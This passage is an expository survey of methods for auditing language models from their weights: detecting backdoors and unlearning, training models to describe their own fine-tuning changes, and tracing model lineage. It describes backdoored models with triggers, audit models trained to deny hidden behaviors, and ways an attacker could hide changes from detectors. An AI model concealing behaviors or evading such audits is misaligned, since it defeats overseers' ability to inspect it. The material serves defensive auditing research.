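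False alarms become rarer as the range covers more inputs. If ordinary inputs all come from the same source, the nth input has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along any one direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were lower. The table counts an input as flagged if WeightWatch raised an alarm by the end of the model's reply.

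| Fine-tuned models | Triggered or unlearned inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, fifth model | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning, five models | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.00% | 1.79% |
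| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity unlearned | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but that range leaves out the fifth LoRA model. They attribute its lower result to its triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", because these also occur in ordinary chats and widen the normal range. When they retrained the model with three rare strings as triggers, its result rose only to 69.70%.

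Detection rates also depend on how cleanly the backdoor was planted. The first batch of fully fine-tuned models produced incoherent text, and WeightWatch flagged only 56% of inputs containing one type of trigger. After Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the models on better data, it flagged all such inputs.

The last three rows concern unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. For these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether the directions affect behavior by removing them from the residual stream when an input triggered an alarm. Unlearning hazardous biology had lowered one model's score on a test of that knowledge from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the directions raised it to 56.2%, although this required a stricter normal range with 8.54% false positives. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights. The same method did not work on the Harry Potter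 model, which still named the wrong author.

A detector trained on labelled examples can identify backdoored LoRA adapters without forward passes. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five spectral statistics for each of an adapter's four attention matrices and trains a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier correctly labelled every new adapter as benign or poisoned in three model families. Unlike WeightWatch, it needs examples of poisoned adapters and doesn't identify the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

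### What the directions showed in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for undocumented effects of instruction tuning in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected the conversations at the two extremes of every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarized what ten conversations at each extreme had in common.

The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. This partly matched the models' behavior. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Llama had the most directions related to mathematics and Qwen the most related to translation. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

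OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check it. About 0.1% of the examples they sampled concerned Midjourney, which supports that finding. But 3.74% of the examples from the first fine-tuning stage concerned politics, and none of the directions did. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can have little effect on a model's behavior. The number of directions on a topic is therefore a poor guide to how much of the training data concerned it.

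Many summaries, such as "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments," described only where a text broke off. The audit also misses any behavior that doesn't occur in the conversations, so it won't find a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

Projecting the directions into the vocabulary avoids running the model, but the results can be unspecific. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on adapters, including three for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for some combination of layer, direction and sign. There are so many combinations that finding an expected word ranked first in one of them is weak evidence of what a particular adapter learned.

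### Training a model to describe its own change

WeightWatch leaves an analyst with directions to interpret. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train the fine-tuned model to put the change into words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), begins with thousands of fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with a known change. The researchers then train one extra LoRA adapter that makes every copy answer a question about its change correctly. With the adapter added, a matrix in copy i computes

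x W_base + x ΔW_i + x B A

Each copy has its own difference ΔW_i, which stays fixed during training. All copies share the adapter matrices B and A, and training adjusts only these two. If the adapter has learned something general, adding it to a new copy should make that copy describe a change that nobody has labelled.

In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and asked 100 new ones, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

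| Method, tested on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking directly, without the adapter | 1.21 |
| Guessing from replies to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| The same 20 questions, with the secret code | 4.73 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 |

DIT therefore did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code. It scored almost as high when the trigger was an invisible character, which did not appear in the adapter's training data. But it needs many examples, and scored only 3.24 with 72 training copies.

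In the second test, each copy had learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and DIT had to recover the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 3.65 for a method in which the copy wrote a story and another model summarized it.

The adapters failed outside the task they had learned. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter 1.22 on topics, barely better than asking without an adapter. On copies with all their weights fine-tuned, the topic adapter's score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. They suspect that naming a trigger is harder because the model would have to work backwards through the computation that recognizes it. *LoRAcles* reports some success at naming triggers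 by using language models that take adapter weights as input.

DIT gets its information about the change from the weights, but it has to run the fine-tuned model to produce an answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter mainly interprets the weight difference or the activations that difference produces. An adapter also works only for models derived from the same base.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a 70-billion-parameter model and a wider range of planted behaviors. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained to deny them. An automated investigator identified the behavior in 59% of attempts when given the adapter and 53% when given the next best tool. But when a model had none of the behaviors in the adapter's training set, the adapter often made it report one anyway,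 so a confident description is weak evidence by itself.

Both studies trained their adapters on deliberately planted changes. Ordinary fine-tuning can also have side effects, such as making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tuned models, measured how each model's safety had shifted from its base model's, and trained adapters to report the shifts. The adapters could also report shifts for models and safety categories outside the training set.

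### Counting changed weights

Simpler tools only subtract one model's weights from the other's and summarize the differences. Weightscope, an open-source program, compares two models on Hugging Face tensor by tensor and lists the average change and the share of weights that changed. The results can show which layers fine-tuning affected and expose a renamed copy of an existing model. Its developers also present the figures as a sign of whether a model "barely changed or was deeply fine-tuned", but the figures are less reliable for this purpose.

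The share of changed weights is a poor indicator of behavior because almost any training changes almost every weight. In the rank-one example, two of the four weights changed. If the same input direction had produced the output (4, 3) instead of (0, 5), all four would have changed, but the update would still be a single rule of the same strength. In Altaf's experiments, at least 99.99% of the weights changed whether the model trained on instructions, computer code or scrambled text. The share also depends on the number format, since rounding can erase small updates.

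The size of the change is also an unreliable guide. Altaf added random numbers to every attention and MLP matrix in the base Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix, and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the average change in effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions that a weight matrix uses.

| Added to the base model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank |
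|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.5% | none |
| Random update of the same size | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Real singular values with random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Real update | 64.5% | 0.13% |

Updates of equal size either ruined the model or turned it into a working assistant. The third row shows that even the correct singular values are useless without the right directions. Altaf's random updates barely changed the effective rank, yet they destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. This weakens the argument in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues that post-training is superficial because it leaves the effective rank nearly constant. Shrinking the real update to about 75% of its size even improved the model, raising accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8% in a separate test with randomly sampled answers.

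### Long training, merged models and missing bases

Subtraction becomes less informative the further a model moves from its base. If the two sets of weights have equal length and their cosine is c, the length of their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times that of either set. This ratio is 0.14 for a cosine of 0.99 and 1.26 for a cosine of 0.20. At a cosine of zero, half of the difference's squared length comes from the base model's weights with their signs reversed, so the strongest directions in the difference may reflect what the base model lost as much as what the new one gained. Altaf measured cosines between 0.20 and 0.60 for three Qwen2.5 models after long further training on mathematics or code. By comparison, the fully fine-tuned backdoor models in the WeightWatch tests had trained for only 100 to 500 steps.

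Post-training often has several stages, and when the final model is compared with its base, a large change from one stage can make a small change from another hard to detect. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the first stage changed the weights by 9.8% of their size and the two later stages by less than half a percent each. An analyst interested in a later stage should subtract the weights saved just before that stage, if the developer has released them.

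Merged models combine the weight differences of several fine-tuned models, and SVD may not separate them. Suppose one model's difference turns the input (1, 0) into (5, 0), and another's is the earlier rank-one update, which turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 5). Their sum has the rows (5, 3) and (0, 4). Its SVD gives the output directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each an equal mixture of the two models' outputs, because SVD directions must be at right angles and the two input directions are not. The analyst would see two rules that neither model had learned. If one of the original models is available, subtracting its contribution solves the problem. If the merged models came from different bases, there is no single base to subtract.

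When the base model is unavailable, an analyst can apply SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, the method caught every triggered input in two models but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three, and 7% is no better than flagging inputs at random.

Using the wrong base is riskier because the result can look normal. Altaf found that the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main released version of its supposed base, but 0.995 with a checkpoint stored elsewhere in the same repository. Yet subtracting the wrong base produced a difference about as concentrated as subtracting the right one. A cosine check detects this mistake, and there are more elaborate tests of common origin for weights that someone has disguised.

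Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could also hide changes from WeightWatch by reordering the coordinates of the fine-tuned model's residual stream. This would make subtracting the base's weights meaningless without changing what the model does. The unusually large difference from the base would show that something was wrong, but not what the attacker had added.

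## Finding common origin in large collections of models

Before subtracting a base model's weights, an analyst must identify the base, and publishers don't always name it. Cisco notes that Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models, and that a publisher can describe a modified copy as trained from scratch. A model's lineage is the series of earlier models, if any, from which its weights descend. Companies want to trace it to check licence terms and to find every model that may have inherited a known flaw.

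Lineage research mixes several questions that need different evidence. One is whether two models share an ancestor, as two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 do even though neither descends from the other. Another is which of several candidate base models a particular model came from. Sharing an architecture or a training recipe does not establish either kind of relationship. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and tokenizer, but their developers trained them separately from scratch, so a lineage test should report no relationship.

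There is also no agreed definition of a shared ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from independent random weights. Cisco's definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, requires a chain of derivation between the trained weights. It counts distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, as a link.

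| Pair of models | Zhu and colleagues | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| A base and its fine-tuned version | related | related |
| A teacher and a distilled student with its own random start | independent | related |
| Two separate runs from the same random start | related | independent |
| The same architecture, trained separately from different random starts | independent | independent |

The second row matters most in practice. A distilled student may contain none of its teacher's weights, so comparing their weights is unlikely to reveal the connection.

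### A table of exponents for each model

Zhang and colleagues summarize each model as a table of tail exponents, which they call its spectral signature. They compute α with the Hill estimator, using the larger half of the eigenvalues, for the four attention matrices and the three gated MLP matrices in every block. A model with 32 blocks therefore gets a table with 7 rows and 32 columns, which reduces billions of weights to 224 numbers.

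To compare two models, they take the row for one type of matrix from each table and compute Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. They then average the seven correlations:

similarity = (1/7) Σ Spearman(row i of model A, row i of model B)

Suppose the query matrices in a four-block model A have α values of 3.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 4.0. If model B has 3.3, 2.6, 2.7 and 5.0, its correlation with A is 1, because both models have their lowest α in block 2, the next lowest in block 3, and so on. If model C has 2.9, 3.1, 2.4 and 3.5, its correlation with A is 0.4.

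The signature is useful for tracing lineage because fine-tuning barely changes it. When Zhang and colleagues tracked α during training, all the layers began with similar high values, and the pattern across depth settled after about 16,000 steps. The pattern therefore comes from training rather than random initialization, so two separately trained models could develop similar patterns if their developers used similar recipes.

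The table shows Zhang and colleagues' similarity scores next to the cosine similarity of the raw weights. The comparisons are with Llama-2-7B, except for the merged model.

| Comparison | Spectral signature | Cosine of raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Added noise as large as the weights' own spread | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 0.89 | 0.90 |
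| 70% of the weights set to zero | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| EvoLLM-JP, a merged model, and three source models | 0.80–0.87 | 0.99 |
| Llama-7B, trained separately | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Five other unrelated models | 0.60–0.77 | 0.01–0.27 |

No threshold on the signature score separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones, because Llama-7B, an earlier Meta model that is unrelated, scores higher than the true relatives that were merged or pruned. The cosine of the raw weights separates every pair in the table correctly, but it is much easier to defeat. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the MLP neurons, the cosine fell to 0.00 while the signature score stayed at 1.00.

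Multiplying a layer's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant also left the signature unchanged. Both results are expected, because neither change affects α. The tests did not include uneven changes inside an attention head or rescaling of individual neurons, which can change α and so could disguise a copied model.

Using products of attention matrices avoids the problem inside attention heads. GhostSpec, an earlier method, compares the singular values of such products. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests it gave the unrelated Llama-7B a score of 0.94, so a method that resists disguise can still produce false matches.

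### Families, clusters and benchmark scores

To find out which base a model came from, Zhang and colleagues chose the candidate with the most similar signature. They tested this on 128 models derived from eight bases with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and chose correctly for 126 of them (98.44%). The errors mostly involved versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B.

This is a good result for sorting models whose base is known to be among the eight. But the procedure always picks one of the eight, even for a model trained from scratch or derived from another base. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often the procedure would lead to false accusations against independent developers.

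Zhang and colleagues also grouped the 136 models without using the family labels. They evaluated the groups with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each group is compact and far from the others. Signatures made from α scored 0.91, compared with 0.81 for spectral norms and 0.88 for a measure combining shape and scale. Three other clustering algorithms applied to the α signatures scored 0.73. The silhouette score does not measure whether the groups match the true families, and the researchers chose the number of groups to maximize this score.

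The performance prediction experiment used 499 models from a public leaderboard, with between 19 million and 70 billion parameters. To predict a model's benchmark score, the method finds the three models with the most similar signatures and averages their known scores, weighting each by 1/(1 − similarity). For example, neighbors with similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 get weights of 100, 50 and 10. If their scores are 60, 54 and 40, the prediction is 56.9. The method doesn't assume that a lower α means a better model.

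The table gives the average error in percentage points over 100 random splits of the collection. The two baselines, EmbedLLM and LLM DNA, both need forward passes.

| Benchmark | Spectral signature | EmbedLLM | LLM DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
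| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

The signature did better than EmbedLLM on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. It was also much faster to compute, taking 337 seconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2,633 for EmbedLLM and 5,393 for LLM DNA.

Part of this success probably comes from recognizing which family a model belongs to. A random split can put one fine-tuned version of a base model in the training set and another in the test set, and the known scores of the first are then a good guess for the second. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing fine-tuned models that scored more than five points above their base. Among models derived from Llama-13B, the average error was 1.55 points on MMLU and 1.94 on TruthfulQA. The predicted and true rankings agreed significantly in seven of eight combinations of family and benchmark. The exception was MMLU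 among models derived from Llama-2-13B.

### Matching models of unequal depth

A developer can make a smaller model by deleting some of a larger model's layers, which leaves the two signature tables with different numbers of columns. Zhang and colleagues therefore match every layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order. They use dynamic programming, which builds the best overall match from the best partial ones, to find the match with the smallest average difference between the standardized α values. If the deeper model's values are 5, 3, 4 and 6 and the shallower model's are 5, 4 and 6, the best match skips the deeper model's second layer.

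They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model. The matching cost was 0.26, compared with 0.95 for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. The best match skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model, as did a match that Zhu and colleagues had derived from activations. This agreement is better evidence than the similarity score, because the search favors layers that fit, and even unrelated Qwen had a similarity of 0.77 after matching, compared with 0.89 for the true relative.

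The method also works on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with several alternatives and use only some of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues average α over these alternatives. They describe Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE as derived from the Qwen2.5-14B family and report a similarity of 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B. Two fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B models scored 0.87 and 0.84, while Llama-2-13B scored 0.04. The 0.91 score is consistent with their description, but it can't confirm the derivation by itself, because the unrelated pair of Llama models scored 0.92.

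### The same series or the same base

Models in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, share a developer, an architecture and most of a training recipe, but have separately trained weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, August 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of relationship between models: independent origin, same series at different sizes, and shared base.

The first score, Trace, uses one number per matrix, the Frobenius norm, which can be computed from the squared weights without an SVD. For each type of matrix, the norms form a profile across depth. If one model has fewer layers, interpolation stretches its profile to the length of the other's. Trace is the Pearson correlation between the two profiles, averaged over the types of matrix.

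| Relationship | Pairs | Lowest Trace score | Highest Trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Same series | 10 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Shared base | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

Trace clearly separates the shared-base pairs from the rest, but older methods did so equally well. Trace's contribution is distinguishing same-series pairs from independent pairs. A randomly chosen same-series pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair with probability 0.85 under Trace and 0.66 under PDF, an older score that correlates the standard deviations of the weights across layers. PDF also gave a score of 0.956 to Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which are unrelated.

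Still, individual Trace scores can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.62, higher than the 0.45 for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The evidence is also thinner than the study's count of over 110 pairs suggests, because only 57 are distinct and the rest are slightly noisy copies of them. The noise changed some scores sharply. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03. The query-key rescaling that leaves the spectral signature unchanged does change these profiles, so it could disguise a model's origin.

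For models with a shared base, Chen and colleagues add a second score, subspace alignment, which compares directions. If each model had only one direction, the score would be the cosine of the angle between them, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8. The method takes the 256 strongest singular directions on one side of each matrix and uses another SVD to compute 256 cosines between the two models' sets. For each type of matrix, it averages the three lowest cosines in each layer, then averages the three lowest layer results. The final score is the average across all types.

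This score falls as fine-tuning continues. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 10% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples, and 0.889 against a version fine-tuned on all of it. Trace was at least 0.998 for both comparisons. The score for Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version was only 0.184.

Subspace alignment averages only the three lowest cosines, so it measures the worst cases by design. For the model trained on all of Alpaca, averaging the 20 lowest raised the score to 0.979, so most of the directions had barely moved. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B's weights to four bits gave a score of 0.357, lower than the 0.823 for the official instruction-tuned version. A low score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned beyond its base model.

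### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco released *Model Provenance Kit*, an open-source lineage tool that can compare two models or search a database of about 150 base models for one model's closest relatives.

The kit first checks configuration files, without loading any weights. If the architectures match closely enough, it stops and returns "Confirmed Match". It compares the weights only if the configuration check is inconclusive. Cisco describes this first check as a fast way to resolve many cases with high precision.

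This rule conflicts with Cisco's own account of the problem. Cisco says that a configuration file can't show whether weights were copied, and its constitution lists a shared architecture as insufficient evidence. Two separately trained models can have identical configurations, just as they can have identical file headers, and under the published rules the kit would confirm a match without examining either set of weights. A "Confirmed Match" from the first stage therefore means only that the architectures match. The kit does avoid some false matches, since Cisco reports that it correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2.

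The second stage is a genuine weight comparison. It combines five signals:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | the cosines between the embeddings of selected tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | a histogram of the lengths of the token embeddings |
| Norm layer fingerprint | the learned gains of the normalisation layers |
| Layer energy profile | the Frobenius norm of each layer across depth |
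| Weight-value cosine | corresponding weights, or statistics of corresponding layers |

The embedding anchor signal is particularly good at resisting disguise by rotation of the residual stream, which changes every embedding but leaves the angles between them unchanged. The layer energy profile is similar to Trace and shares its sensitivity to rescaling. The last signal is harder to assess because Cisco's announcement says it compares weight values directly, while the software's documentation says it compares per-layer statistics.

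The kit averages the signals it can compute and leaves out the rest, for example when the models have different numbers of layers. It reports tokenizer similarity separately and doesn't include it in the average, because models can use the same tokenizer without sharing weights, as StableLM and Pythia do.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.70. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, accuracy was 96.4%, precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) was 98.1%, and recall (the share of related pairs found) was 94.6%. These figures correspond to three missed related pairs and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers. That could explain the missed pairs, but the two models in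 the false match are unrelated.

The reported accuracy may also be too high. According to the documentation, Cisco set the weights of the five signals using a benchmark of 111 pairs, the same number as in the reported test. If these are the same pairs, the test measures how well the kit fits the examples used to tune it.

One false match among 56 unrelated pairs is a rate of 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be nearly 10%. Even at 1.8%, comparing an independently trained model with 150 unrelated bases would produce between two and three false matches on average. The rate may be lower in ordinary use because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a search still needs a stricter threshold than a single comparison.

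### From pairs to an atlas

Pairwise scores can be assembled into a map of a whole collection, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposed. According to Zhang and colleagues, this atlas combines distances between models' weights with metadata, so users can search for similar models and trace where a model came from.

An atlas needs metadata because the distances between models don't show which one descends from which. Suppose models B and C each differ from A by a distance of 1, in perpendicular directions, so that B and C are about 1.41 apart. A may be the base of both, or B may be the base of A and A the base of C. The distances are the same in either case. Release dates or a publisher's description can decide between these histories, although both can be wrong. An atlas also has to allow a model more than one parent, since merged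 models inherit weights from several.

A collection of models can also show relationships that are ambiguous in individual pairs. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to public documentation, some started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own. Using only the kit's five weight signals, they found each model's 15 nearest neighbors in a catalog of 184 models, 12.0% of which were Qwen models.

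| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Number | Average share of Qwen neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% |

To test whether this order could be due to chance, they randomly reassigned the 37 models to the three groups 100,000 times. None of the reassignments produced as strong a trend, which gives a p-value of 0.00001. This p-value overstates the strength of the evidence, because several models belong to the same development series and so aren't fully independent.

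The result describes groups of models rather than individual ones. Even the Qwen-based models had only about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbors, so the neighbors alone would not reliably identify a model's base. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the similarities as support for the documented lineage rather than proof of derivation.

### False matches in a licensing dispute

A false match can lead to an accusation that a developer broke a licence or lied about training a model from scratch. Cisco considers a false match more harmful than a missed relationship, which a later audit may still find, so its constitution treats doubtful pairs as independent.

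In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage faced such an accusation. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another AI company, found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the normalisation gains of Upstage's Solar Open 100B and those of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned the Chinese model. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the match a statistical illusion and disclosed training logs and checkpoints.

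A high cosine is weak evidence here because gains are usually positive and can have similar sizes in unrelated models. For example, the gains (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.99, although their correlation is −0.5. The norm layer fingerprint, one of the five signals in Cisco's kit, also uses a cosine of normalisation gains.

To judge whether 96.8% is remarkable, we need the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores for unrelated models. Those models should match the disputed pair in everything but ancestry, such as architecture, size, tokenizer and training recipe. Otherwise the test may only detect a shared recipe. For example, the unrelated Llama-7B has a spectral signature score of 0.92 with Llama-2-7B, which would look exceptional if we compared it only with the scores of Mistral and Qwen.

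The null distribution also has to include many unrelated pairs. If an analyst ranks a disputed score among the scores of n unrelated pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). That minimum is 0.14 for the six unrelated models in Zhang and colleagues' similarity test and 0.036 for Chen and colleagues' 27 independent pairs. An analyst who searches 150 bases needs a p-value of about 0.0003 for each comparison to keep the overall risk of a false accusation below 5%. That would require roughly 3,000 suitable unrelated pairs, far more than these studies have.

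Zhu and colleagues avoid this requirement by creating the null distribution from one of the disputed models. They shuffle the order of model A's MLP neurons, which doesn't change what A computes, and score each shuffled copy's similarity to model B. If A and B started from independent random weights, A's original neuron order has no connection to B's, so the original score is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled scores. If it is higher than all 999 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/1,000.

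A faster version matches each neuron in A to a similar neuron in B and tests whether the matched neurons are in the same order. With ten neurons, those of two independent models would be in the same order about once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the test can produce very small p-values without thousands of shuffles.

These p-values remain valid even if both developers used the same data and recipe. The test assumes that A's random initialization and training procedure treat all neuron positions alike, as common methods do. Because it assumes nothing about B, a developer who knows how A was trained can use the test without trusting B's publisher.

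Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, including pairs with Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2.

Someone who copies a model can defeat this version by shuffling its neurons before release, which would hide a real relationship but wouldn't make an independent model appear related. Zhu and colleagues' second test first uses activations to realign the neurons, and it also works for models with different architectures. Its p-values are not exact, although across 141 independent pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be.

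Even an exact p-value can't show which model came first, whether both descend from a third model, or whether a licence allowed the copying. Answering those questions requires other records, such as dated checkpoints, training logs and the licence itself.

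## Programs that learn to read raw weights

Lineage tests use measures that a researcher chose in advance, such as a tail exponent or cosine similarity. A program can instead learn from examples what to look for in the weights. Some are neural networks trained on the weights of many other networks, and others are language models that take the weights as input. Both kinds can work without running the models whose weights they read, although the reading program itself has to run.

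### Networks trained on other networks

In weight-space learning, each training example is a whole network with a label, such as its test accuracy, its dataset or the learning rate its developers used. A program trained on enough of these examples can predict a new network's label from its weights. Han and colleagues describe early studies in which standard tools, such as boosted decision trees and ordinary neural networks, predicted accuracy and training settings. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, by Unterthiner and colleagues, statistics of the weights accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy.

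A program that predicts accurately within one collection of networks may not do so on another. If the networks that trained longest have both the largest weights and the best accuracy, the program can predict a network's accuracy from the size of its weights alone. This rule would fail on networks trained in a different way.

Reordering a network's neurons can also change a reader's output, even though the network still computes the same function. Suppose a reader has learned to double the first weight in the file and ignore the rest. It outputs 2 for the two-neuron network that computes the distance between a and b, but −2 if the neurons swap places. Researchers can add reordered copies to the training data, but there are far too many orders to include them all.

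A better solution is a reader whose output can't depend on the order of the neurons. For a network with one hidden layer, the reader can apply the same learned function to every neuron's weights and add the results. If the function multiplies the length of a neuron's input weights by the size of its output weight, each neuron in the example contributes √2, so the total is about 2.83 in either order.

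Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the next layer's weights. Han and colleagues describe two designs that handle this, DWSNets and NFN. Their layers are equivariant, meaning that reordering the target network's neurons reorders the reader's intermediate numbers in the same way. A simple equivariant layer replaces each weight in a matrix with a weighted sum of four numbers: the weight itself, the average of its row, the average of its column and the average of the whole matrix. The reader learns only the four multipliers. Adding up the final layer's numbers then gives a result that doesn't depend on neuron order. Later designs also account for rescaled neurons and reversed signs.

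Other programs treat the target network as a graph, in which each neuron is a node that carries its bias and each weight is a link between two nodes. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so the order of the nodes makes no difference. The same program can also process networks of different shapes.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running the target model on a set of learned test inputs and reading its outputs. Weight changes that preserve the model's function do not affect these outputs, but the method needs forward passes, so it is not weight-based.

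Han and colleagues also mention a reader that predicted the accuracy of undocumented models on Hugging Face. But most of the evidence comes from small networks, and Kabra and colleagues note that nobody has verified that the same information can be recovered from the weights of large language models. Each reader predicts only the properties it was trained on, so an auditor looking for an unknown problem needs one that can answer a wider range of questions.

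### Weight Oracles

A language model is an obvious candidate for reading weights because people can ask it questions in words, but iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* lists several obstacles. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights but accepts at most 131,072 tokens of input, so only 0.0016% of its weights would fit at one per token, or 6.71% at 4,096 per token. The language model should also give the same answer after harmless changes to the weights it reads, such as reordering attention heads. Training it requires many models whose workings are already known.

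Kabra and colleagues avoided these size and labelling problems by training their own very small targets. Their reader, or oracle, is a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. The targets are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings. A learned matrix turns each row of a target's weights into a vector that takes the place of one token. A tag added to the vector identifies the matrix the row came from.

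They first tested whether the oracle could calculate with these weights. Given a matrix and a vector, it had to find the largest entry of their product. Accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the tags, the oracle never learned the task.

Computing the output of a whole MLP block was harder, and accuracy stayed at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, so a classifier given only the input also scores about 45%. The oracle had learned this shortcut instead of learning to use the weight matrices. Kabra and colleagues then had the oracle do five matrix multiplications, one at a time, and used ordinary code for everything in between, such as normalisation and the non-linear function. This reached 99.0% accuracy on new targets.

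Ordinary code could have done the entire calculation exactly, so this result has no direct practical use. But it shows that a language model can learn to work with weights it has never seen, and that its difficulty is in chaining several steps.

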